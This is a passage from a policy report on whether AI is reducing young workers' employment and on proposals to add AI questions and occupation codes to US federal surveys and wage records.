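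Most of the difference between the ADP data and the survey came from a few industries. In professional, information and financial services, the jobs least exposed to AI grew faster than the most exposed by 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. In education, health care and public administration, the least exposed jobs grew faster by 7 points in the ADP data, but the most exposed grew faster by 24 points in the survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses explain only part of this difference.

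Young people who once would have joined a bank or software firm may be finding similar work at hospitals, schools and public agencies. The ADP sample may miss this shift because it follows a fixed set of firms and contains few small ones. The authors acknowledge that jobs lost at those firms may have reappeared elsewhere and warn against applying their 19 percent figure to the whole economy.

Some of the missing workers may also be working for themselves. Palagashvili found that the number of self-employed people without employees rose by 20 percent in the ten most exposed occupations between 2022–2023 and 2025, but barely changed in the ten least exposed. Those figures cover workers of all ages, so they do not show how many people in their early twenties switched to self-employment.

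The most recent test with CPS data is Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026). It covers June, July and August 2026, because Fairlie and Wu thought this might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to appear. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the result.

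This is useful evidence against a sudden crisis, but it does not contradict the Stanford finding. A computer science graduate who works in a café because no software company is hiring counts as employed in the CPS, but could be one of the workers missing from an exposed occupation in the ADP data. The CPS sample is also small enough that a moderate rise in unemployment might not be statistically significant.

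### Exposure and adoption

Most of these studies compare occupations by their exposure to AI. The main advantage of this measure is that researchers can calculate it for every occupation without knowing what each employer does. But exposed jobs are also more likely to require a degree and to allow work from home, so anything that hurts educated office workers can look like an effect of AI.

Even studies that use the same survey can produce different results. Goldschlag lists one study that matched CPS records to AI exposure scores and found little difference in employment, and another that linked exposure to lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours.

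The alternative is to compare employers that have adopted AI with employers that have not. This measures actual use, but employers choose whether to adopt. A fast-growing company may both buy AI tools and hire more people because it has money to spend. A struggling one may adopt AI to cut staff. Either way, a simple comparison would give the wrong answer about AI's effect on jobs. Adoption can also affect workers at other firms if the adopter takes their employers' customers.

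Deciding which firms count as AI adopters is also difficult. In the Census Bureau survey, 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function, but workers used it for their tasks at 23 percent of firms. In a separate survey of adults described in Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, 45 percent of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026. Workers at a firm that reports no AI use may therefore be using it every day, which would make any difference between adopters and non-adopters harder to detect.

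ADP removes the names of its client firms, so the Stanford researchers could not compare firms that use AI with firms that do not, and compared states instead. In the states where people use Claude most, young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 19 percent. The decline was smallest in the states where people use it least. This pattern is consistent with an effect of AI, but states with heavy AI use may also have more technology companies and remote work.

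### Interest rates, education and remote work

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then slowed their hiring. Either could have reduced hiring of young programmers even if AI had no effect.

The Stanford researchers tested both explanations. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations made little difference. When they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations stayed at about 18 percentage points. But this second test is weaker than it appears, because the sensitivity measure is based on interest-rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods. It may not capture how the 2022 increases affected software or consulting firms.

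Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation made a bigger difference, halving the gap to 9 points. If AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn from textbooks, this adjustment removes part of AI's own effect, and the unadjusted gap is closer to the truth. If the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared for work, the adjusted gap is the better estimate. The payroll data cannot show which is right, but exposed jobs shrank even among occupations in which fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, which is difficult to explain by education alone.

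Researchers also disagree about the role of remote work. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler used job postings and online professional profiles to argue that it accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and young workers' jobs, perhaps because managers prefer not to train beginners remotely. When the Stanford researchers applied a similar method to payroll data, the link with AI remained. However, Fairlie and Wu found some evidence connecting unemployment in summer 2026 with the availability of remote work.

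After adjusting for interest rates, education and remote work together, the Stanford paper found a gap of 8 points that was no longer statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. The estimate for the same workers at the same firms therefore ranges from 8 to 18 points, depending on which adjustments are used.

### Slower hiring or layoffs

Palagashvili told the senators that the pattern was "more consistent with slower hiring than with layoffs", Roll Call reported. The payroll data support this. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. The occupations differed in how many new people employers hired.

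The Burning Glass researchers reached the same conclusion about white-collar work. They also found that, in industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average. That share hardly changed in the economy as a whole. The Stanford researchers cite some contrary evidence from a study of unemployment insurance claims in California, which found tentative signs of more layoffs among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI.

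Slower hiring can shrink a young workforce quickly, even if no one is dismissed. In an occupation that people enter at 22, a group of 100 workers aged 22 to 25 might need 25 new hires a year to replace those who turn 26. If employers cut hiring to 20 a year, the group falls to 95 after one year, 90 after two and 80 after four. The number of workers over 30 would not have changed by then.

But AI is not the only possible cause of a hiring slowdown. The whole US job market has had few hires and few layoffs. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank Goldman Sachs expects this to last another year. People looking for a first job suffer most in such a market because they have no job to keep. Exposed occupations could be hit harder simply because more of their workers start after college, at 22 or later. The Stanford researchers reply that they found a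 similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that do not require a degree.

### When the decline began

Palagashvili also points out that job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and that young people in less exposed groups have had a harder time too. Both facts suggest that something broader than AI was already slowing hiring.

The payroll data also show changes before ChatGPT. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed rose by about 13 percentage points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. Measured from mid-2020, the decline is almost twice as large as when measured from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so much of it happened before most people had heard of generative AI.

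Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, reply that the pandemic boom had already reversed by November 2022, when exposed jobs were back to about where they had been before it. If the decline had only been a return to normal, it should have stopped then, but it continued for more than three years, well after interest rates had peaked.

This is a good answer to the claim that the whole decline was a correction after the pandemic, but a weaker one to the claim that hiring slowed for other reasons. In the example of the 100 young workers, employers cut hiring only once, but employment kept falling for four years. So a lasting drop in hiring at the start of 2023 could keep widening the gap until the end of 2026. Anyone who blames interest rates would still have to explain why hiring stayed low after rates came down. Payroll data for 2027 will be a better test, because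 the effect of a single drop should have stopped growing by then.

Johnston and Makridis (2026), in *AI, Output, and Employment*, date AI's first effects to 2021, when AI tools for businesses came onto the market, rather than to the later release of ChatGPT. They found that greater exposure to AI was associated with 4 percent higher employment where AI probably needs a human working with it, and had no significant effect where AI can work independently. If they are right about the date, 2022 is too late to serve as a clean "before" period. But employers were also recovering from the pandemic in 2021, which makes it harder to separate the effects of AI from those of the recovery.

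A Census Bureau working paper by Tucker offers a partial check from government records, using quarterly figures on hiring by age and industry. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), the paper found that early-career hiring in exposed industries fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, but that after adjustments some of the trends may have begun earlier. The update cites the paper in support of its own results. The paper supports the general pattern but doesn't settle when the decline began.

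### Which data would help with which dispute

Several of these disagreements continue because nobody has the records needed to resolve them. The proposals that witnesses described at the Senate hearing would supply some of those records.

| Disputed point | Missing data | What the data could show |
|---|---|---|
| Is the gap for young workers national, or mostly at ADP's clients? | Occupations in the wage records | Whether young people lost exposed jobs across nearly all employers or moved to different ones |
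| Is AI responsible, or something else about office work? | Businesses' answers on AI linked to their hiring and pay records | Whether similar firms hired differently after adopting AI |
| Are employers hiring less or dismissing more? | Hires and layoffs by occupation | Which of the two changed in exposed jobs |
| Does AI replace junior workers' tasks or help with them? | Questions to workers about tasks | Whether duties and hours changed among people who kept their jobs |
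| Are missing workers unemployed or self-employed? | Timely counts of new one-person businesses | How much work moved off company payrolls |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their ideal data source would be updated frequently and cover every job in the country, with each worker's age and occupation. Wage records that included occupations would come closest, though they would still give a clearer picture of where young people's jobs went than of the reasons.

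New data would help least with the argument about timing. A survey question added in 2027 will have no answers from before ChatGPT to compare with, and employers cannot reliably reconstruct which tasks their staff did in 2021. Researchers will have to rely on existing records for the years before ChatGPT.

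## What new questions would federal surveys ask?

Four current efforts would add questions about AI to federal surveys: a letter from nine senators, the PREPARE Act, the AI DATA Act, and BLS's own plan. Several of the same senators are behind the first three, but they chose different surveys. The PREPARE Act does not name JOLTS, which counts hires and layoffs, and the AI DATA Act does not name the CPS.

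| Survey | Senators' letter | PREPARE Act | AI DATA Act | Agencies' own plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPS | Extra questions on AI and tasks | New or better AI questions | Not named | – |
| JOLTS | Occupation and pay of people hired or leaving; number of hires, postings and layoffs related to AI | Not named | Monthly results by industry, occupation and area | – |
| BTOS | No specific request | New or better AI questions | AI use and changes in hiring, published quarterly | Repeat the longer set of AI questions |
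| American Time Use Survey (ATUS) | Not named | New or better AI questions | Measures of digital tools at work | AI questions for two years from January 2027 |
| Long-term study of young people | New group, with AI questions | Not named | New group every ten years | New group from 2027 |
| Annual Business Survey; Occupational Requirements Survey | No specific request | New or better AI questions | Not named | – |

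### The senators' letter

In a letter of March 5, 2026, Senators Warner and Hawley and seven colleagues urged the Labor Department, BLS and the Census Bureau to collect better data on AI and work. The signers included three sponsors of the PREPARE Act and all three senators who later introduced the AI DATA Act. They based their request on a statement accompanying the 2026 spending law. The statement encourages BLS to evaluate AI's effects, including "job loss, creation, and displacement". It did not require BLS to collect anything new, and neither did the letter or the Senate committee's fiscal year 2019 request.

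The senators suggested CPS supplements, which are extra questions that interviewers ask in certain months. For JOLTS, they wanted employers to report the occupations and wages of the people they hire and the people who leave. Employers would also report how many hires, job postings and layoffs were directly related to their use of AI.

The senators' proposal would be a large change to the simple JOLTS form. The survey collects six numbers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics: total employment, job openings, hires, quits, layoffs and discharges, and other separations. A hospital that hired 40 people last month currently reports only that number for hires. Under the proposal, it would also have to break down the 40 by occupation and report their pay.

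The question about AI could also miss much of its effect. If AI has mainly slowed hiring, as the payroll data suggest, the people affected were never hired, so employers would not count them among their hires or layoffs. The senators also did not ask for the ages of new hires, so JOLTS could show that employers were hiring fewer programmers, but not whether the decline was mainly among young ones.

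The letter's third request was for a new group of participants in the National Longitudinal Surveys, which follow the same people for decades. BLS was already preparing a group planned for 2027, and the Foundation for American Innovation warned in June that little time was left to add questions on AI.

### The PREPARE Act's five surveys

Section 203 of the U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, as introduced, would give the Census Bureau and BLS one year to revise five surveys. The Census Bureau would revise the Annual Business Survey, BTOS and the CPS. BLS would revise ATUS and the Occupational Requirements Survey, in which employers describe the training, physical effort and mental demands of their jobs. The questions would have to seek information on:

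- the types of AI in use, so that analysts can separate language models from simple predictive models, for example
- the occupations or tasks that AI affects most
- changes in skill requirements or training because of AI
- how intensively and how often people use AI
- results of that use, such as changes in time spent or in the quality or quantity of output

The bill does not assign these subjects to particular surveys, so the agencies could divide them. Employers in the Occupational Requirements Survey could describe new skills, and workers in the American Time Use Survey could describe how they use AI during the day. Types of AI would be hard to cover in a household survey because many workers do not know what kind of model their software uses.

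Even businesses may find that question difficult. *Proposed Supplement Questions*, the draft of the first longer set of AI questions for BTOS, listed 18 technologies for businesses to choose from, plus "other". A large language model fits five of them: large language models, deep learning, neural networks, machine learning and natural language processing. A company whose staff used only ChatGPT could correctly tick all five boxes, while an identical company might tick one.

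The same draft already covered several of the bill's other subjects. It asked businesses whether AI replaced or supported work done by employees, whether the amount of automation was limited, moderate or high, and whether they had hired staff trained in AI. In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed to repeat its AI supplement with minor changes, according to *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey*. The PREPARE Act would therefore mostly continue existing work in BTOS, but it would do much more for the CPS, which has no AI questions.

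The one-year deadline would be tight. The bill also requires the Labor Department to invite public comments and hold a workshop within 180 days, then report on the workshop within another 45 days. The agencies should use those results "to the extent practicable" when they write the questions. If the report came out on day 225, they would have 140 days left to write the questions, test them and get approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). A new federal survey normally goes through a 60-day comment period and then a 30-day one, which would take up 90 of those days.

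The second BTOS supplement took almost six months to go from conditional approval to its first responses, even though the Census Bureau had an existing survey and an earlier supplement to build on. OMB approved the plan on May 29, 2025, on condition that the bureau submit the final questions after cognitive testing, in which people explain how they understand a question. The bureau followed with a request, *BTOS AI Supplement Nonsub*, and the first businesses answered on November 17. To meet the PREPARE Act's deadline, agencies might have to start writing questions before they knew the workshop's conclusions.

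Section 203 authorizes no additional money for any of this.

### The AI DATA Act

Mark Kelly of Arizona, Banks, and Todd Young of Indiana introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act* (2026), or AI DATA Act, on June 10. Besides measuring AI, the bill is meant to protect existing surveys. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency (AI DATA) Act of 2026* (Kelly, 2026), some important labor surveys are vulnerable because no law expressly authorizes them. An agency can generally drop a survey more easily if no law requires it.

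The bill would write three surveys into the Wagner-Peyser Act, the law behind the national system of labor market information. Kelly's summary identifies them as JOLTS, ATUS and the National Longitudinal Surveys, though the bill doesn't use those names. The Labor Department would have to run a monthly survey of job openings, hires and separations, with data "grouped based on industry, occupation, and geographic area". The data would also have to be sufficient to assess changes in labor demand associated with AI and automation.

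The time-use survey would have a looser requirement. It would have to collect enough information to evaluate the use of "digital tools and emerging technologies in the workplace", and the department would publish data each year on how technology, including AI, affects work patterns. The long-term surveys would have to start a new group of participants every ten years. The existing youth groups began 18 years apart, in 1979 and 1997. A person who was 14 in 1997 was almost 40 when ChatGPT came out, and the surveys had no younger group to show how AI affected people starting their careers.

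The Census Bureau would have to use BTOS to collect data on AI adoption and associated changes in hiring, separations, job openings, business operations and demand for particular occupations. It would publish the results every quarter for ten years. BTOS already produces figures on AI use more often than quarterly, but the details come from the longer supplement.

The second supplement ran for 12 weeks, so publishing results like these every quarter with the same design would mean running it almost continuously. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) estimated that the questionnaire with the AI supplement would take businesses about 20 minutes, so answering all four rounds would take about 80 minutes a year. The bureau could instead ask a few of the questions regularly and leave the rest for occasional supplements.

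Finally, the Departments of Labor and Commerce would publish an annual report on AI and the workforce, also for ten years. Under the bill, they would "overlay" industry-level BTOS data with figures from BLS surveys. The report could show that hiring fell in industries where many businesses used AI, but without linked records it could not show whether those businesses were the ones that hired fewer people.

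### The time-use questions planned for January 2027

BLS has its own plan to add questions about AI to ATUS, in which people report what they did over the previous 24 hours and for how long. The questions would cover whether people have used AI tools, what tasks they use them for, how use differs between demographic groups and occupations, and how it relates to time spent on work, housework, education and leisure. They would run for two years from January 2027, according to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026).

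No other federal survey links AI use to a full record of a person's day. If AI shortens a task by an hour, the worker might go home early, do more work or spend the hour checking the AI's output. A survey that measured only the time saved could not distinguish these outcomes. With the diary, BLS could at least see whether people who use AI work shorter days than similar people who do not.

The diary normally records time on the job as "work" without breaking it into tasks, so the new questions would have to ask about those. Longer hours among AI users would not mean that AI had lengthened their day, since a lawyer, for example, may turn to AI because of too much work.

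The sample is also small. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) contacts about 2,060 households a month for the survey. If a third of them took part, BLS would have roughly 16,500 diaries after two years, perhaps 10,000 of them from people with jobs. An occupation with 0.2 percent of all jobs would account for about 20 of those 10,000 diaries. The results could be used to compare office workers with manual workers, or large occupational groups with each other, but not programmers with accountants.

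When the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey (ATUS) Artificial Intelligence (AI) Questions* (2026) appeared on July 10, BLS was still seeking OMB's clearance for the plan. Comments were due by September 8, and no public notice of clearance had appeared by early December.

A January start depends on an unusually quick second stage. The Census Bureau opened the first comment period for its latest revision of the Annual Business Survey in September 2025 and the second, 30-day period in February 2026 (Census Bureau, *Annual Business Survey*, 2026). A gap of that length would push the end of the second ATUS comment period into mid-January. However, the government shutdown in the fall of 2025 may have slowed the Annual Business Survey review.

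### How wording changes the answer

The BTOS revision of November 2025 is the clearest example of how much survey results depend on a question's wording. It raised the measured rate of AI use from about 10 to 17 percent. A furniture maker that used AI only to write advertisements could reasonably answer no to the old question, which covered use "in producing goods or services", but would answer yes to the new one, which covers use in "any of its business functions". Grundy and Breaux report that the rate stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026.

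The revision also helped explain why surveys of US workers had found that 35 to 40 percent used AI on the job, while BTOS put business use at only 5 to 7 percent. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes most of that gap to the old question. In the European Union's business survey, 21 percent of firms that use AI use it in production, while 35 percent use it in marketing or sales. Across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it for production.

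The St. Louis Fed used the European pattern to estimate that 34 percent of American firms were using AI for some purpose in early 2025. Months later, the revised BTOS question produced half that figure. The researchers suggest that the question format partly explains the gap, because the European survey lists eight specific technologies, which may remind firms of uses they would otherwise forget.

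However, a longer list does not always make much difference. The second BTOS supplement listed 15 business functions and produced a figure of 18 percent, barely more than the single question did. Lists of technologies may prompt people better than lists of functions do. American firms may also spread AI across their departments differently from European ones, in which case 34 percent was too high.

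Surveys of workers have the same problem. In March 2026 the Census Bureau asked about AI in its Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey, which runs every two months. The bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55 percent of workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks, such as finding information or writing. But 30 percent of those workers had not used it in the last week. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a Northeastern University survey, counted only people who used AI for work at least once a month.

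| Who counts as using AI at work | Share of workers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Has used it for at least one of 11 tasks | 55% | Census Bureau |
| Uses it at least once a month | 45% | Lazer and colleagues |
| Used it in the last week | About 39% | Calculated from Census Bureau figures |
| Used it every day in the last week | About 13% | Calculated from Census Bureau figures |

Three of these four figures come from the same respondents to one survey. One senator could cite 55 percent as evidence that AI has taken over the workplace, and another could cite 13 percent to dispute that.

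The answer options also affect how precisely a survey can measure time saved. The Census Bureau asked people who had used AI in the last week how many more hours they would have needed without it. Its highest category was more than four hours, which 15 percent chose. The average for all users would be about 1.9 hours if those people saved 5 hours on average, but about 2.9 if they saved 12. Lazer and colleagues found that 9 percent of workers saved eight or more hours a week and accounted for more than half of all the time saved. Adding a category for "eight hours or more" would reduce the uncertainty with almost no extra effort.

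### What counts as AI

Rogers had this kind of problem in mind when she asked senators for standard definitions. Both Senate bills use the definition of AI in a 2020 law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. That is broad enough to include a bank's fraud filter or delivery-route software, which businesses used long before ChatGPT.

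The PREPARE Act would let the agencies use a narrower definition in their surveys. They could, for example, limit a question to language models or leave out AI that is not at the frontier of development or adoption. A narrower definition would help because most of the current argument about jobs concerns generative AI, and workers are more likely to know whether they used a chatbot than whether they used "machine learning".

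A narrow definition can also go out of date. A question about chatbots written in 2023 would have missed many of the AI agents that now carry out long tasks with little supervision. Keeping the old wording makes an agency's figures less relevant, but updating it means they are no longer comparable with earlier ones. To reduce this problem, an agency can give half the sample the old question and half the new one for several months. The difference between the two groups then shows how much of any change comes from the wording.

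The bill does less to make definitions consistent between surveys. The secretaries of labor and commerce would have to consult each other about the scope of "artificial intelligence", but would have to seek consistency only "as appropriate and feasible". BLS could ask about language models while the Census Bureau asked about all AI. A gap between workers' answers in ATUS and employers' answers in BTOS might then come entirely from the different definitions.

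Another part of the bill, section 404, comes closer to what Rogers wanted. It would direct the Labor Department to lead an effort to develop federal standards for data related to AI, and to help states and local governments develop theirs. But using the standards would be voluntary. The simplest improvement would be for both agencies to ask the same question about AI use in every relevant survey, followed by any other questions each survey needs. The bill would allow this but not require it.

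### The cost of detail in JOLTS

The AI DATA Act calls for data by industry, occupation and area. With 20 industries, 22 broad occupation groups and 50 states, there are 20 × 22 × 50 = 22,000 possible combinations, or cells.

JOLTS samples about 21,000 establishments, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note*. The figure of 16,000 that some sources still cite probably comes from an earlier design, since the bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey* (2018) gives about 16,500. Even the larger sample has fewer than one establishment per cell. The Foundation for American Innovation estimates that only 7,000 to 8,000 establishments complete the survey each month, or about one for every three cells.

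This exaggerates the problem in one respect, because an establishment can report on several occupations. A hospital, for example, employs nurses, cleaners, accountants and cooks. If 7,500 establishments respond and each has workers in five of the 22 occupation groups, there are 37,500 reports to divide among the cells.

| Results published by | Number of cells | Average reports per cell |
|---|---|---|
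| Occupation group | 22 | About 1,700 |
| Occupation group and four regions | 88 | About 430 |
| Occupation group and industry | 440 | About 85 |
| Occupation group and state | 1,100 | About 34 |
| Occupation group, industry and state | 22,000 | About 1.7 |

Real reports would be much less evenly spread than this. Many would also show no hires or layoffs, because a small office may have only a few workers in an occupation and go months without replacing any. To get an average of 30 reports in each of the 22,000 cells, BLS would need 132,000 responses a month. At the present response rate, it would have to contact about 370,000 establishments, nearly 18 times as many as now.

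But the bill may not require every combination. "Grouped based on industry, occupation, and geographic area" could mean three separate sets of results, one for each. BLS could then publish national figures for each of the 22 occupation groups and keep its current results by industry and region, which would still supply the occupational detail that JOLTS lacks. However, BLS would probably need to redesign its JOLTS sample to represent each occupation well, because it currently chooses the sample by ownership, region, industry and size.

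Broad groups would also hide some of the changes that worry lawmakers, because programmers are grouped with data scientists and help-desk staff. Congress could clarify the requirement by specifying which combinations it wants and how precise they need to be.

### Shorter questionnaires and their limits

The Foundation for American Innovation has drafted questions for agencies to use. It proposes three for the monthly CPS: whether a person used generative AI for work in the past month, how often, and whether their employer provided it. Interviewers would first read a short definition of generative AI that names products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

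The CPS already records whether people have jobs, how many hours they work and, for some of them, what they earn. Adding questions about AI use would let researchers compare users and non-users in the same occupation, which exposure scores do not allow. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, which draws on a private online survey, found that in most occupations fewer than half of workers use generative AI. Because the CPS interviews the same households more than once, researchers could also see whether people who reported using AI in one interview were more or less likely than others to have a job at a later one.

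The samples for individual occupations would still be small, and relatives would answer for many of the workers. The Census Bureau could test how reliable those answers are by interviewing some of the workers directly and comparing the results.

The foundation also suggests a yearly CPS supplement with 21 questions, on topics such as time saved, training, employers' rules, and reasons for not using AI. One asks whether AI has changed the number of people in the respondent's immediate team. Interviewers would ask this only of employed people who use generative AI at work, so it would miss workers who lost their jobs when a whole team closed. A similar question for people who recently became unemployed would fill part of that gap, though they may not know why their employer let them go.

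Every added question takes up respondents' time. The Annual Business Survey takes an average of 1 hour and 17 minutes to complete, and the Census Bureau expects 230,000 responses, so one extra minute would take businesses about 3,800 more hours in total. A CPS interview takes only about 10 minutes, so an extra minute would make it about 10 percent longer. JOLTS is voluntary, so employers who find it too much work can stop answering.

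GAO regards falling response rates as a risk to the quality of the jobs report. Fewer responses make estimates less precise, so a long AI section that discouraged people from responding could weaken the unemployment figures it was meant to help explain. The effect on accuracy is harder to predict. BLS notes that response rates are a poor guide to bias, which depends on whether the people who drop out differ from those who stay. If heavy AI users were more willing to answer questions about AI, losing even a modest number of other respondents would make AI use look more common than it is.

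A supplement is safer in this respect than a permanent addition to the monthly interview, because it lengthens the interview only in certain months. But it produces data less often. Because AI changes so fast, a reasonable compromise would be to ask one or two questions every month and the longer set once a year.

The foundation would rather add occupations to wage records, which nearly all employers already file, than extend JOLTS. It argues that detailed questions about individual workers would burden employers and reduce participation, and that the survey would still cover only a few thousand employers.

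## Could linked government records show which jobs are changing?

Government records already track most American workers from one employer to the next, but in most states they don't include workers' occupations. Palagashvili wants to add that information and link the records to businesses' survey answers about AI. The PREPARE Act would take a smaller step by starting a pilot data series on moves between selected occupations.

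### How wage records reach the Census Bureau

After each quarter, an employer sends its state's unemployment insurance office a list of everyone it paid, with their names, Social Security numbers and total pay. The state uses the list to assess the employer's unemployment tax and to decide whether workers who lose their jobs qualify for benefits. It also shares the records with the Census Bureau, whose Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics (LEHD) program combines them into a national file that links workers to their employers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) is building a similar file from states that choose to take part, according to its *Wage Records Program*.

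Suppose a 24-year-old leaves a bank in March and starts at a hospital in August. Both employers report her pay under the same Social Security number, so the Census Bureau can see her move from finance to health care, the gap between the jobs and the change in her pay. But it can't see whether she was a programmer in both places or became a receptionist. Researchers would need to know that to tell whether young people who once would have joined banks and software firms are now doing similar work elsewhere.

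The file includes industry because industry describes the employer, and one code can cover a whole workplace. Occupation varies from worker to worker, and states do not need it to calculate a tax or a benefit.

Wage records cover far more people than any survey. Data Quality Campaign's *Workforce Pell and Wage and Occupation Data* (2026) reports that they cover more than 85 percent of the working population. The main groups left out are self-employed people and federal employees, along with railroad workers and some farm, student and nonprofit workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Records Program Technical Notes*.

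The drawback of these records is that they arrive late. Equitable Growth puts the lag for the LEHD files at four to six months. Goldschlag puts it at about nine months for the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, the statistics on hiring, separations and pay that the Census Bureau publishes from those files. If employers cut junior hiring in January 2027, researchers might not see it until late summer, and the public might not see it until the end of the year.

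Goldschlag suggests speeding this up with the National Directory of New Hires. Employers must report each new hire to their state within 20 days, and states pass the reports on at least twice a month. The directory would give earlier figures on hiring, but they still wouldn't show occupation unless the Census Bureau could add it from another source.

### What section 104 of the PREPARE Act would require

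Section 104 would have the Census Bureau produce regular statistics on how workers move between occupations. The Labor Department would have 240 days after the bill became law to designate at least 15 occupations. It would consider how much AI might cause job losses or shortages in each one and whether the data would be feasible to collect. It would have to publish a new list at least every two years.

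The bureau would publish its first results, covering one quarter, within 18 months. After that, it would have to cover at least one quarter in each fiscal year until the requirement lapsed four years after enactment. If the bill became law in January 2027, the bureau could comply with as few as three quarters of data. That might show where workers in an occupation usually go, but would be a short record for detecting a trend.

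The U.S. Senate bill allows the bureau to use any lawful source, including federal surveys, government records and links between agencies' data. It also mentions payroll data that companies provide voluntarily, and small pilot projects with states whose wage records include job titles or occupation codes.

None of these sources would be enough alone. The CPS might include about 100 people in a small occupation, and if three of them changed occupation in a month, their destinations would be almost no guide to where the occupation's other workers go. State records cover many more people, but a programmer who moved to a state without occupation codes would drop out of the occupational data. With 15 starting occupations and more than 800 possible destinations, the bureau would also have over 12,000 combinations to track, so it could probably publish only the most common ones.

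The bill also lets the Census Bureau publish a report instead of the series if it decides that the series is impracticable or would cost substantially more than it is worth. The report would have to identify the barriers, describe the changes in law, funding or standards that would remove them, and compare the costs with the benefits. Since section 104 authorizes no additional money and few states collect data on occupations, the bureau could well take this option, which would leave workforce boards like Clark's without new figures.

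### Which states already collect occupations

In 2021, eight of the 53 jurisdictions that run unemployment insurance programs collected occupation codes or job titles, or planned to, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *An Inventory of Employee-Specific Data Collected on Unemployment Insurance Wage Records* (2022). More states have since started collecting them. The table below combines that inventory with *Including SOC codes on unemployment tax returns*, a guide for employers from the payroll company Insperity, and Education Commission of the States' *Education and Workforce Benefits of Enhanced Wage Records*. The table may omit some states.

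| State | What employers report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Occupation code | Collected since the 1980s |
| Nebraska | Main job title | Added by 2021 |
| Indiana | Occupation code | Added by 2021, but not required according to Insperity |
| Washington | Job title or occupation code | Required since late 2022 |
| Louisiana | Occupation code | Required since early 2023 |
| South Carolina | Occupation code | Required since early 2024 |
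| West Virginia | Occupation code | Required since early 2024 |
| Virginia | Job title | Law passed |
| Connecticut | Occupation code or job title | Planned in 2021 |

Washington State already uses the information to see where graduates find work. In one set of studies, the state's education data center found that a high proportion of nursing graduates were working in their field within a year (ERDC, 2026).

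States have more trouble getting accurate answers. State officials interviewed for *The case for enhanced wage records* (Evermore and Raderman, 2026) often described employers that enter the same occupation for everyone. A hospital might list its nurses and cleaners as doctors, for example. Errors like this could badly distort research on AI. If a software company reported its whole staff as programmers and then laid off its customer service team, the records would show a loss of programming jobs.

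Employers can provide job titles more easily than standard occupation codes, but titles can be ambiguous. An "associate" could be a lawyer or a shop assistant. Some states are considering asking for titles anyway and having software assign the codes, which might produce fewer errors than asking a payroll clerk to choose from hundreds of occupations.

### What employers object to

Companies that operate in several states, and the payroll firms that file for them, object mainly to the confusing mix of state requirements. Evermore and Raderman also found that employers who see no value in the extra reporting may ignore it, do it carelessly or lobby to end it. States that already require it advise others to ask only for information that employers probably already have, and not to punish early mistakes.

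A single national format would remove much of this burden, because payroll companies could build it into their software once. Employers would do most of the remaining work at the start, since they could reuse a worker's occupation code every quarter until that person changed jobs. It is therefore more reasonable to ask for occupation in wage records than in a monthly survey.

Congress could require employers to report more about their workers. Federal law already requires them to report names, Social Security numbers and wages, and Evermore and Raderman suggest adding to that list. The PREPARE Act would not add to it. States would also need money to check the new data, but their basic federal funding for running unemployment insurance has fallen by about a third since the mid-2000s, after adjusting for inflation.

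States may add occupations to their wage records even if no AI bill passes. The federal government is extending Pell Grants, its main grants for low-income students, to short job-training programs. Under draft rules, states would have to show, starting in 2029, that 70 percent of a program's graduates found work in a related occupation or a comparable one that is well paid, highly skilled or in demand. The Data Quality Campaign says states will eventually need occupation codes in those records to do this. The America First Policy Institute's *Modernizing Employment Data Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would require the codes, partly to evaluate training and detect benefit fraud.

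Goldschlag describes another option that would require nothing from employers. People write their occupation on their federal income tax returns, and researchers have made progress in turning those answers into standard codes. The Census Bureau could match the codes to the same people in its LEHD files. This could cover every state much sooner, but the agencies would need approval to share the data and time to check the matches. People also file only once a year, so the returns could not show when in the year someone changed occupation.

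### Comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not

Occupation codes would show which jobs were shrinking, but not whether the employers cutting them used AI. Palagashvili therefore wants the Census Bureau to link the LEHD files to businesses' answers about AI in the Annual Business Survey and the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). Researchers could then look at what each firm did instead of relying on a manager's opinion of whether AI had affected employment.

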